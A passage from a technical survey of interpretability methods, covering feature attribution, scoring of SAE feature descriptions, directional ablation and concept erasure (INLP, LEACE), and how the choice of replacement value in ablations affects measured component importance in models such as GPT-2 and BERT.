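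H is the activation, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to it, and F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient ∇F is the rate at which F changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass through the model computes this gradient for a prompt.

Guo and colleagues prove that recordings of activations and outputs do not, in general, determine α. If the recorded activations vary only along certain directions, one can add to F a term that is zero on every recorded activation but grows along some other direction. This leaves the recordings unchanged, along with every correlation, significance test or probe weight computed from them, but the effect of pushing along the new direction can now have any size and either sign. In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the recordings covered at most ten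 dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering push lay outside them. A larger sample would cover more directions, so the result is a warning about gaps in the data and does not mean correlations are always uninformative.

Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four pairs of models and SAEs and recorded whether the log-probability of the answer rose or fell. When the effect was nonzero, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably in part because it used only the last token. It therefore predicted no change when a feature was active only on earlier tokens, which was wrong whenever the ablation had an effect.

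In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. They also found that sets of features chosen by attribution had larger average effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight. Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute gradients with little compute, so there is little reason to choose features for an intervention by correlation alone. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so researchers still have to run the intervention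 to learn the effect of a large one.

### Scores that need no description

Simulation is expensive, so later work often uses simpler scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two that are now common. In detection, a language model uses a description to predict which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. Both include texts that do not activate the feature, and both cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

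Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a rule could score on such tests without using the description or the meaning of the text. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160 on the same neurons. Fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, allowed similar shortcuts. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 examples, for instance, are cut so that the feature's strongest activation usually falls on the middle token.

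| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL neurons (simulation, correlation) | Predict activity on the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 features (fuzzing, balanced accuracy) | "Yes" if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 features (fuzzing, balanced accuracy) | Use only the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
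| Neuronpedia, Gemma features (fuzzing, balanced accuracy) | Use only the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |

GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used the first rule, which Chen devised after examining the data. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code. If that reconstruction is wrong and the marks on the inactive examples were random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, no longer clearly better than the language models. Even if the models did not use these rules, the rules show that a respectable-looking score can come from how the test was built, so the score alone is poor evidence for a description.

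A better test compares a feature's real description with one taken from another feature. Chen cut texts at random points, so that the model could not use position as a clue, and scored 49 features with a commercial model called Jev. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with those from other features. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. Descriptions therefore help a model predict activations even without the shortcuts. The shortcuts may distort the level of the scores more than the order of the features. Jev's scores on the original texts and the random cuts had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a planned test did not show that the position shortcut had reordered the features. With only 49 features and one scorer, the test could easily have missed a partial reordering.

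van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found a more serious problem with comparing individual features. They scored features of SAEs trained on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in every score than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone explained 59% of the variation and the type of SAE less than 7%.

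Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For simulation, it was approximately zero when only the random draw changed (estimates of −0.02 and −0.05 for the two models), and the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was more reliable overall, but on this test it reached only 0.18 and 0.07. Simulation scores stayed reliable when the descriptions were reworded (0.86 and 0.93). Average scores also moved much less than the scores of individual features, so checking only the averages would miss the unreliability.

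Chen's data looked steadier. Splitting each set of texts in half gave an estimated ceiling of about 0.9 on agreement between rankings. Chen kept the descriptions fixed and used a different scorer and SAE, so the instability may depend on the setup. A researcher who plans to select particular features should at least repeat the scoring on several draws.

Detection and fuzzing also don't measure how strongly a feature is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested the effect of this on 80 artificial features, each with high, middle and zero levels of activation. Each feature had one correct description and one that swapped the high and middle levels. Methods that check only whether a feature is active, including those similar to fuzzing, scored the correct description higher for at most 22 features. A method that sorts activations into levels did so for 67, and DAME, another scoring method,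 did so for all 80. These results matter for descriptions that specify strength, such as "mild criticism, and especially insults", but they are not a general ranking of the methods, because the test targets a known weakness.

### Scoring a description by its effects

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. For such cases they proposed an intervention score. They steer the model with the feature while it writes, then measure how much more probable the description z seems to another language model after reading the steered text i than after reading ordinary text g:

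S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

A strong enough push can make the model repeat a single word, which would be trivial to describe. Features are therefore compared only at equal push strength, measured by how much the push changes the model's next-token probabilities. Real SAE features scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE, and the descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

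Features with high fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average, so someone who discards every feature with a low fuzzing score will lose many whose effects have a simple description. The result does not show that a description that predicts activations well is bad at predicting effects, because Paulo and colleagues used different descriptions for the two tests, one written from inputs and one from outputs.

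*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposed two methods that use little compute to write descriptions from outputs. VocabProj projects the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and lists the tokens it favours, and TokenChange amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose probabilities change most. Adding them to descriptions based on inputs substantially improved the results, although the output-based evaluation was noisy and neither method can describe an effect that has no corresponding tokens. VocabProj does not intervene on the model, so its reliability depends on the layer. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), projection in early layers often returns the tokens that activate the feature, while in late layers it comes closer to the real effect of steering. In the middle layers, neither the projection nor the activating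 texts reliably described that effect.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test of effects. It steers a model separately with the target feature and two random features, then has a judge model use the description to pick out which of the three sets of texts came from the target. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The test requires the feature to have a recognisable effect, but descriptions that are too broad can pass easily because the alternatives are random. If a feature makes the model write about bread, the description "food" will usually be enough to distinguish its texts from those produced by features for legal language and sports results. Using a feature for cheese as one of the alternatives would expose the error.

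## Removing what a probe reads

To test whether a model uses the property that an accurate probe reads, a researcher can delete that property from the activations and run the rest of the model. Directional ablation does this by deleting a single direction. Its results are easy to misread because deleting the probe's direction often leaves information about the property in the activations.

### Cutting out one direction

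Let w be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w

This is the ablation formula given earlier, with the reference point μ set to zero. The new activation has no component along w, so the original probe gives every input the same score. The researcher then measures how much the model's performance on its task drops. Researchers usually take a large drop to mean that the model used the property, and no drop to mean that it did not.

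Both conclusions assume that the property is gone from h′. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example where it remains. Suppose a property y is +1 or −1 and a layer stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first number has w = (1, 0), and the cut leaves h′ = (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second number.

If the later layers read only the second number, deleting the first doesn't hurt the model's performance, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use y. If the later layers read only the first number, the model fails at its task even though the second number still holds y. This shows that the model relied on the deleted number, but not that it fails when y is unavailable. It also doesn't show that y mattered, because deleting the first number would do the same damage if it held something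 merely correlated with y.

How much of the difference between two classes remains after removing a direction depends on which direction is removed. Let d be the difference between the classes' average activations, and let w be the unit vector along the removed direction. Removing w changes d to d − (d·w)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to d. In Jiang's example, d is (2, 2), so removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which a new probe can find. Removing (1, 1)/√2 would leave no difference. A regularised logistic regression would choose that direction, because spreading the weight evenly over identical copies keeps the weights small. But copies in a real network are unlikely to be equally noisy. A probe gives more weight to the less noisy copy, so w is no longer parallel to d and part of the difference remains.

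Cutting along d itself makes the two class averages equal, and then no linear probe can achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the activation. This is because the logistic loss is convex, so a probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class average, which is now the same point for both classes. A single cut can therefore make a two-class property unreadable to linear probes, but only if the researcher picks the right direction, and only on data like those used to estimate the averages.

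Jiang trained small networks to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity), the result of a series of permutations, and the nesting depth of brackets. The networks included transformers and Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang deleted the direction of a logistic-regression probe and trained a new probe on what remained. In a transformer tracking brackets, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. In a Mamba model tracking parity, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. After one deletion, the new probe was within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, the same deletion reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third, so the damage came from disturbing one copy of a property that was still fully readable.

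Jiang therefore recommends a refit check: training one new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the drop. If the new probe still recovers the property, a small drop doesn't show whether the model needs it.

Two technical faults can also produce a misleading finding of no effect. The first arises because researchers usually rescale every coordinate of the activations to the same spread before they fit a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale divides each weight by its coordinate's spread, which favours coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it hardly changed the activations. The second fault is fitting the probe to activations from one point in the model and intervening at another. For example, a common software option returns the last layer's activations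 after a final normalisation step, while the intervention edits them before that step.

### Removing every direction a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the removal. The researcher trains a probe, deletes its directions, and trains another on what remains, until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all the collected directions from the running model at once. Elazar and colleagues measured how this erasure changed the model's behaviour, a method they called amnesic probing. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much erasing that property worsened BERT's word predictions.

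Applying the method to Jiang's networks led to the opposite conclusion from deleting single directions. Jiang reports drops as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a drop of 1 means that the network does no better than guessing. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction caused a drop of between 0 and 0.049. (An appendix gives 0.19 and 0.32 for two of the parity networks, which is hard to reconcile with that range.) Erasing the whole subspace caused a drop of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039.

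Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity. Erasure caused a loss of 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused losses of 0.024 and 0.013. A model that starts at 100% accuracy on this two-way task and loses 0.71 ends at about 65% accuracy. These averages come from only four fine-tuned copies of each model, and the losses from erasure have standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19.

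The erasure was also incomplete. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across the pretrained models and tasks before erasure reached Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the drops in performance as lower bounds. But the drops could also be too high, because the 256 erased directions, a third of the 768 in these models, may carry other information that the model uses. The random subspaces were the same size as the erased ones, but the activations may vary less along them. The problem is clear on the bracket task, where erasure lowered Pythia's performance by 0.92 and deleting random directions lowered it by 0.42.

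One small Mamba network shows the limit of any linear method. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe for parity scored 0.514, but the network still did its task perfectly well. The network may not have needed parity at that layer, or it may have kept parity in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, if a and b are each +1 or −1 and y is their product, the average of (a, b) is the same for both values of y. A linear probe then does no better than chance, but a network that can multiply will recover y. Methods for erasing nonlinear information exist, but *LEACE* (2023) notes that protection against one kind of nonlinear reader transfers poorly to others.

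#### When the random control stops working

Another problem is that INLP can remove most of an activation. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of them to erase syntactic dependencies, the grammatical relations between words. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. With so little of the activation left, the comparison provides almost no evidence about syntax.

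Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between the class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE also uses the labels, and provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each deletion, compared with 94% before any deletion. The numbers in brackets show the accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

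| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency (41 classes) | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Fine-grained part of speech (45 classes) | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

INLP did less damage than its random control on two of the three properties, but this does not show that BERT ignores them, because the control was itself so destructive. For fine-grained parts of speech, INLP removed 765 directions, and deleting 765 random ones leaves only three of 768 dimensions. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property did damage while the random control did none. The original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech therefore still holds, but the estimated effect is much smaller. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech caused a loss of 29 points with mean projection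 and 23 with LEACE, compared with the 82 that Elazar and colleagues measured with INLP.

*LEACE* reports the same pattern in models that predict the next word. Erasing part-of-speech information made their predictions much worse, while erasing random subspaces had little or no effect. The size of the drop in accuracy again depended on the erasure method, so it should not be used to measure how much a model relies on a property.

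A second control tests whether the erasure removed too much. The researcher gives the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains its output layer. If the erasure removed only the property, accuracy should recover. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment, accuracy reached 97% for every property after mean projection, but only 87% for syntactic dependencies after INLP, which had evidently removed other useful information. Recovery doesn't prove that only the property was removed, because the retraining can also make up for unrelated damage.

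When Elazar and colleagues masked words in BERT's input and erased information about coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". One would expect such errors from a model that has lost information about which kind of word fits, so they support the claim better than the average drop in accuracy does.

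Erasing a property at one layer also does not keep it out of later layers. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, with all the words visible, and probed the layers that followed. Those probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal. Later layers can rebuild a property from traces that linear probes cannot detect, so a refit check at the edited layer may pass even though the property returns a few layers later.

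### Completeness and selectivity

A good erasure removes all of the target property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defined a score for each of these requirements in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the gap.

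They trained separate validation probes for both properties on data that the interventions had not used. An intervention that removes a property with k possible values should make its validation probe give every value the same probability. The completeness of a removal is

C = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P, U)

where P is the validation probe's prediction after the intervention, U gives each value probability 1/k, and δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Selectivity applies the same distance to the other property:

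S = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before)/m

Here Q is the validation probe's prediction for the property that should not change, and m is the largest possible distance. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity. If the probe was certain to begin with, the intervention also has zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

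At the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. For a property with two values, a completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average. Methods that replace the property with its opposite had higher completeness. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their boundaries, scored 0.72 for selectivity and 1.00 for completeness. FGSM, which makes the change to the activation that most alters a nonlinear probe's prediction, scored 0.40 for selectivity and 0.89 for completeness.

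Each method's strength can be adjusted, and stronger settings eventually removed more of the target property but also changed other properties more. The two kinds of noun number occur together in ordinary text, so a classifier trained to guide an intervention on one also learns some information about the other. *LEACE* and mean projection may reduce this trade-off, but they can't remove it where a model stores two properties in overlapping directions.

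The low completeness of INLP may be partly due to how it was measured. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on normal activations and did not retrain them on edited ones. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so an activation without grammatical number is unlike anything in the probes' training data, and their outputs on it are hard to interpret. In Jiang's example, a validation probe that reads only the first copy of y would indicate complete erasure, while one that reads both copies would not. Retraining the probe on edited activations avoids this problem.

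Which method is best is less settled than the trade-off itself. An early version of the study by Canby and colleagues found linear interventions more reliable in BERT's last three layers, but the version published in December 2025 concludes that nonlinear ones are almost always more reliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for a newer method, HDMI.

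Canby and colleagues also found that more complete and reliable interventions changed BERT's choice of verb more. This is a useful check because a model that gets 98.6% of these verbs right almost certainly uses the number of the subject, so an intervention that does not change its answers must have missed some of that information. But the drops in accuracy from replacing a property and from removing it are not comparable. Replacing singular with plural should make nearly every answer wrong, while a perfect removal should leave the model guessing between two verbs, which would lower its accuracy by about 49 points.

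Averaging the two scores hides that they protect against different mistakes. If removal has no effect, concluding that the model doesn't use the property requires high completeness, since any surviving copy would explain the result. If removal has a large effect, attributing it to the property requires high selectivity. A method with high completeness and poor selectivity can therefore support the first conclusion but not the second, whatever its reliability score.

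### Taking a truth probe apart

The experiments so far delete everything that a probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues instead split a truth probe into SAE features and deleted groups of them. Deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for those that mattered only to the probe.

The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, but this gave them less of an advantage than one would expect. With sixteen features in each group, deleting the shared features flipped 12.1% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features with the most weight in the probe and 5.4% for those the answer was most sensitive to. Sensitivity here is a gradient, but deleting a feature changes it by the amount of its activation, so a feature with a large gradient has little effect if it is barely active. Ranking by probe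 weight has the same flaw, because a feature with a large weight contributes nothing to the probe's score on inputs where it is inactive.

Tiwari and colleagues corrected for this by learning which features best reproduced the probe's scores on the actual statements. This selection took each feature's activation into account but did not use the model's answers. Removing the selected features flipped 17.6% of those answers, more than removing the shared group and almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). Their title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is therefore broader than their result. In this model, what the probe read on real inputs was a fairly good guide to what affected the answer, although the probe's weights alone were a poor one.

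It is less clear that the features represent truth. The researchers had instructed the model to answer falsely. When they deleted the shared features, 90 of 800 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Features that made the model more likely to say "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. Deleting a feature also removes its average contribution, which can itself bias the answers, so the choice of replacement value matters. Jiang's objection applies to the 82% of answers that did not change when the researchers deleted the whole direction, because those answers may have depended on information about truth stored elsewhere.

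### Whether better probes find directions that matter more

A direction that predicts behaviour very well may also be more likely to affect it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) offer evidence for this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied capitulation, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. For each of eight models, they computed a direction as the average difference in activations between conversations in which the model gave in and conversations about the same question in which it held firm. They then tested the direction on questions left out of the fitting.

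They decided in advance to count a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters reached that threshold. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often each model switched away from a correct answer on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Capitulation before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
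|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had an effect whose interval excludes zero. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance but statistical significance does not, since the Qwen2.5-1.5B direction also predicted capitulation better than chance and had no such effect.

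The table supports much less than that. All three intervals overlap, but two estimates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap slightly, so the comparison needs an interval for each difference. If the estimates are independent and roughly normal, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B differs from the effect in Llama by 6.2 points, with an interval from about 1 to 11, and from the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B by 2.7 points, with an interval from about −3 to 8. The first difference is probably real, but the second could easily be zero. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so the experiment cannot rule out that its weak direction matters just as much.

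The estimates also do not rise with AUROC, since the worst direction had a larger effect of the expected sign than the middle one. With three models, the best probe would have the largest effect one time in three by chance, and these models differ in size and family as well as probe quality. Llama also fell into repetitive loops in 13% of its conversations, with and without the deletion. A fairer test would compare many directions of varying quality within one model. The planned deletion in Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have added a fourth point, but the researchers postponed it to stay within their budget.

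The reduction in Qwen2.5-7B is good evidence that the deletion changed its behaviour, although the control was a direction in a different model. Deleting random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would have tested more directly whether the effect was specific to this direction.

Jiang's objection applies mainly to the two null results. Because Aamir and Bin Adil used a difference between averages, deleting their direction comes closer to complete linear erasure than deleting the weight direction of a logistic regression. But they fitted the direction at one layer and deleted it at every layer. The difference between giving in and holding firm may lie along other directions at other layers, and the earlier deletions also change the activations at the layer where they fitted the direction. They report no refit check, so it is unclear whether the deletion left the information in place or Llama does not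 use it.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

A direction detects a behaviour if projecting activations onto the direction predicts the behaviour, steers it if adding the direction changes the behaviour, and silences it if deleting the direction stops the behaviour. A direction that does one of these need not do the others. Successful steering does not establish that the model normally uses a direction, because a strong enough push can change the output even along a direction it does not normally use. Silencing may be a better test, but it is not decisive, because a failure to silence has more than one explanation.

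Suppose again that h = (y, y), and that the model's answer is the sign of the sum of the two numbers. The first number detects y perfectly. Adding −3 to it when y is +1 changes the sum from 2 to −1 and reverses the answer, so it also steers. The model uses the first number on every input, but deleting it doesn't change the answer, because the second copy of y still gives the sum the same sign. Jayabahu's deception experiments, described earlier, may contain a real example. A strong push along the probe's direction could control the model's answer at one layer, but deleting the direction left behaviour unchanged, and a new probe could still read the secret bit.

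Deleting a direction can also fail to stop a behavior because the direction partly measures something else. For example, the first number in an activation might represent how harmful a request is, and the second its length. In the researcher's data, harmful requests score on average 1 higher on the first number and 3 higher on the second. The difference between the class averages is then (1, 3), a direction that detects harmful requests well in these data. Deleting this direction from an activation (a, b) changes the first number from a to 0.9a − 0.3b. Among requests of equal length, nine tenths of the difference in harmfulness remains in the first number, so a model that uses that number to refuse harmful requests can still do so.

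Refitting a linear probe on the original data would miss the surviving signal. The class averages are now equal there, so the new probe would fail and the erasure would look complete. A probe refitted on harmful and harmless requests of equal length would find the signal. The researcher therefore needs data that separate the property from whatever usually accompanies it, ideally data similar to the inputs on which the behaviour failed to change. If the new probe recovers the property, the behaviour persisted because the deletion was incomplete. Otherwise, the model may be working without the property, using it in a nonlinear form, or rebuilding it in later layers.

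## Choosing what to put in place of a removed component

Deleting a direction sets an activation's projection onto that direction to zero. The researcher could instead set the projection to its average, or to the value it took on another input. The same choice arises with a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, because later layers take input from every component and no value represents "missing". The choice of replacement can determine whether a component looks vital or useless.

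### Five replacements

Let A(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output when the researcher replaces A(x) with a. The usual measure of damage is the loss gap:

gap = E[L(M(x, a))] − E[L(M(x))]

L is a loss, such as minus the log-probability of the correct answer. E is the average over inputs and, if the researcher picks a at random, over those picks too. The main ways to choose a are:

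| Ablation | Replacement a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[A(x′)], the average over a set of reference inputs | What happens if the component keeps its average output but stops responding to the input? |
| Resample | A(x′), for an input x′ picked at random | What happens if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one relevant detail changed | Does the component carry that detail? |
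| Optimal | a*, the constant that minimises E[L(M(x, a))] | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the component? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of x. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because π(x) shares most of its words with x and the replacement can still carry information about them. (The reverse operation, restoring a normal activation in a run on the altered prompt, is known as denoising.)

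The details of each method matter too. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position, using 20,000 prompts. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so a mean taken there could reveal which prompt the model was reading. They pooled those positions to prevent this. When zeroing a component, they left it unchanged at the padding token that starts every prompt, where its activation never varies. Attention heads may rely on that token when nothing else in the text is relevant.

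A programming error can also make the intervention remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each attention layer multiplies its heads' combined outputs by a matrix, so every number it returns mixes all twelve heads. Existing code that Huang audited zeroed a head-sized slice of these mixed numbers, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of one whole head. The effects it measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

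### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can harm the model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts false information. This can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and produce a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relies on what the component computes.

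Suppose a component's value a is 4 or 6 equally often, and the model computes from it the logit 2(a − 5), a score that corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) for the positive label. The correct label is positive when a is 6 and negative when a is 4. The intact model therefore gives the correct label a probability of 88%, and its loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13 nats (units based on natural logarithms).

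| Replacement | Logit | Average loss (nats) | Gap (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or −2, always with the correct sign | 0.13 | – | 100% |
| Zero | Always −10 | 5.00 | 4.87 | 50% |
| Resample | 2 or −2, with the correct sign half the time | 1.13 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Mean (a = 5) | Always 0 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 50% |

All three replacements delete the same information, and accuracy falls to 50% each time. The gaps differ because the replacements lead the model to assign different probabilities. Zero makes it assign almost all the probability to the negative label every time, which gives a loss of about 10 nats whenever the label is positive. Resampling makes it assign a fairly high probability to the wrong label half the time. The mean makes it assign 50% to each label, as expected if the model has lost only the information. No other constant does better here, since moving a away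 from 5 adds more loss on one label than it removes on the other. Deletion therefore accounts for 0.57 nats of each gap, and spoofing accounts for the other 4.3 nats of the zero gap.

The mean can also be a bad choice. Suppose the model used (a − 5)² instead, which is 1 whether a is 4 or 6. Resampling the component would then do no harm, because it carries nothing the model uses. But setting a to its mean would make the square 0, which never happens on natural inputs and could do any amount of damage. Optimal ablation would set a to 4 or 6, giving a gap of zero. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in the activation, but neither is true of a language model predicting words. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a real component with two typical values,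 neither of them zero, in the language model RoBERTa.

Resampling avoids unnatural values but still produces unnatural combinations of values, because the other components reflect x while the resampled one reflects x′. Li and Janson point out that a network's activations largely determine one another, so almost any replacement produces a combination that no input would.

### Why no total ablation has a smaller gap than the optimal one

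The proof needs only the definition of a* and the independence of the replacement from the input.

1. For any fixed value a, let g(a) be the model's average loss over all inputs when the component always takes that value. By definition, a* minimises g, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
2. A total ablation picks a from some distribution without regard to x. For zero and mean ablation, the distribution is a single value. For resampling, it is the distribution of the component's natural activations.
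3. Because the pick does not depend on x, the inputs that receive any given value a are a fair sample of all inputs. Their average loss is therefore g(a).
4. The average loss of the whole procedure is an average of these g(a). Every one of them is at least g(a*), so their average is too.
5. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the result for the gap.

Step 3 fails if the replacement can depend on x. In the extreme case, the replacement could be A(x) itself, and the gap would be zero. Counterfactual ablation can therefore have a smaller gap than optimal ablation.

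Every total ablation deletes all the information the component had about x, so if one such method has a larger gap than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation's gap may also be partly due to spoofing, because every available value may be misleading for some inputs.

No formula gives a* for a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may not reach the true minimum. They acknowledge that the best constant may activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is not very strong, because Jiang's experiments found redundant copies of information in small networks. A tiny optimal gap shows that the rest of the model can do the task without the component's information, but the intact model may still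 use it.

### How much of the damage is spoofing in GPT-2 small

Researchers often compare ablation methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". GPT-2 small does this well. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in 2023 to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by role. A group of components that together perform a task is called a circuit.

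Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 heads and 12 blocks of neurons in turn. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other names picked at random. They measured loss by how far the ablated model's predictions moved from the intact model's.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual gap |
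|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% of the damage from resampling and 67% of the damage from mean ablation. If the counterfactual ranking is taken as the standard, the damage from zero ablation is also the least accurate measure of which components matter most.

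That standard is open to question because no independent measure of a component's true importance exists. Li and Janson chose it because a counterfactual prompt keeps most of the original words, which causes fewer conflicts between components. But it also inserts false information, since a head that normally copies "John" will now copy some other name. This may be why the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. The two gaps are close for the median component, so a few components must account for most of the difference between the averages.

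### The dispute between mean and zero

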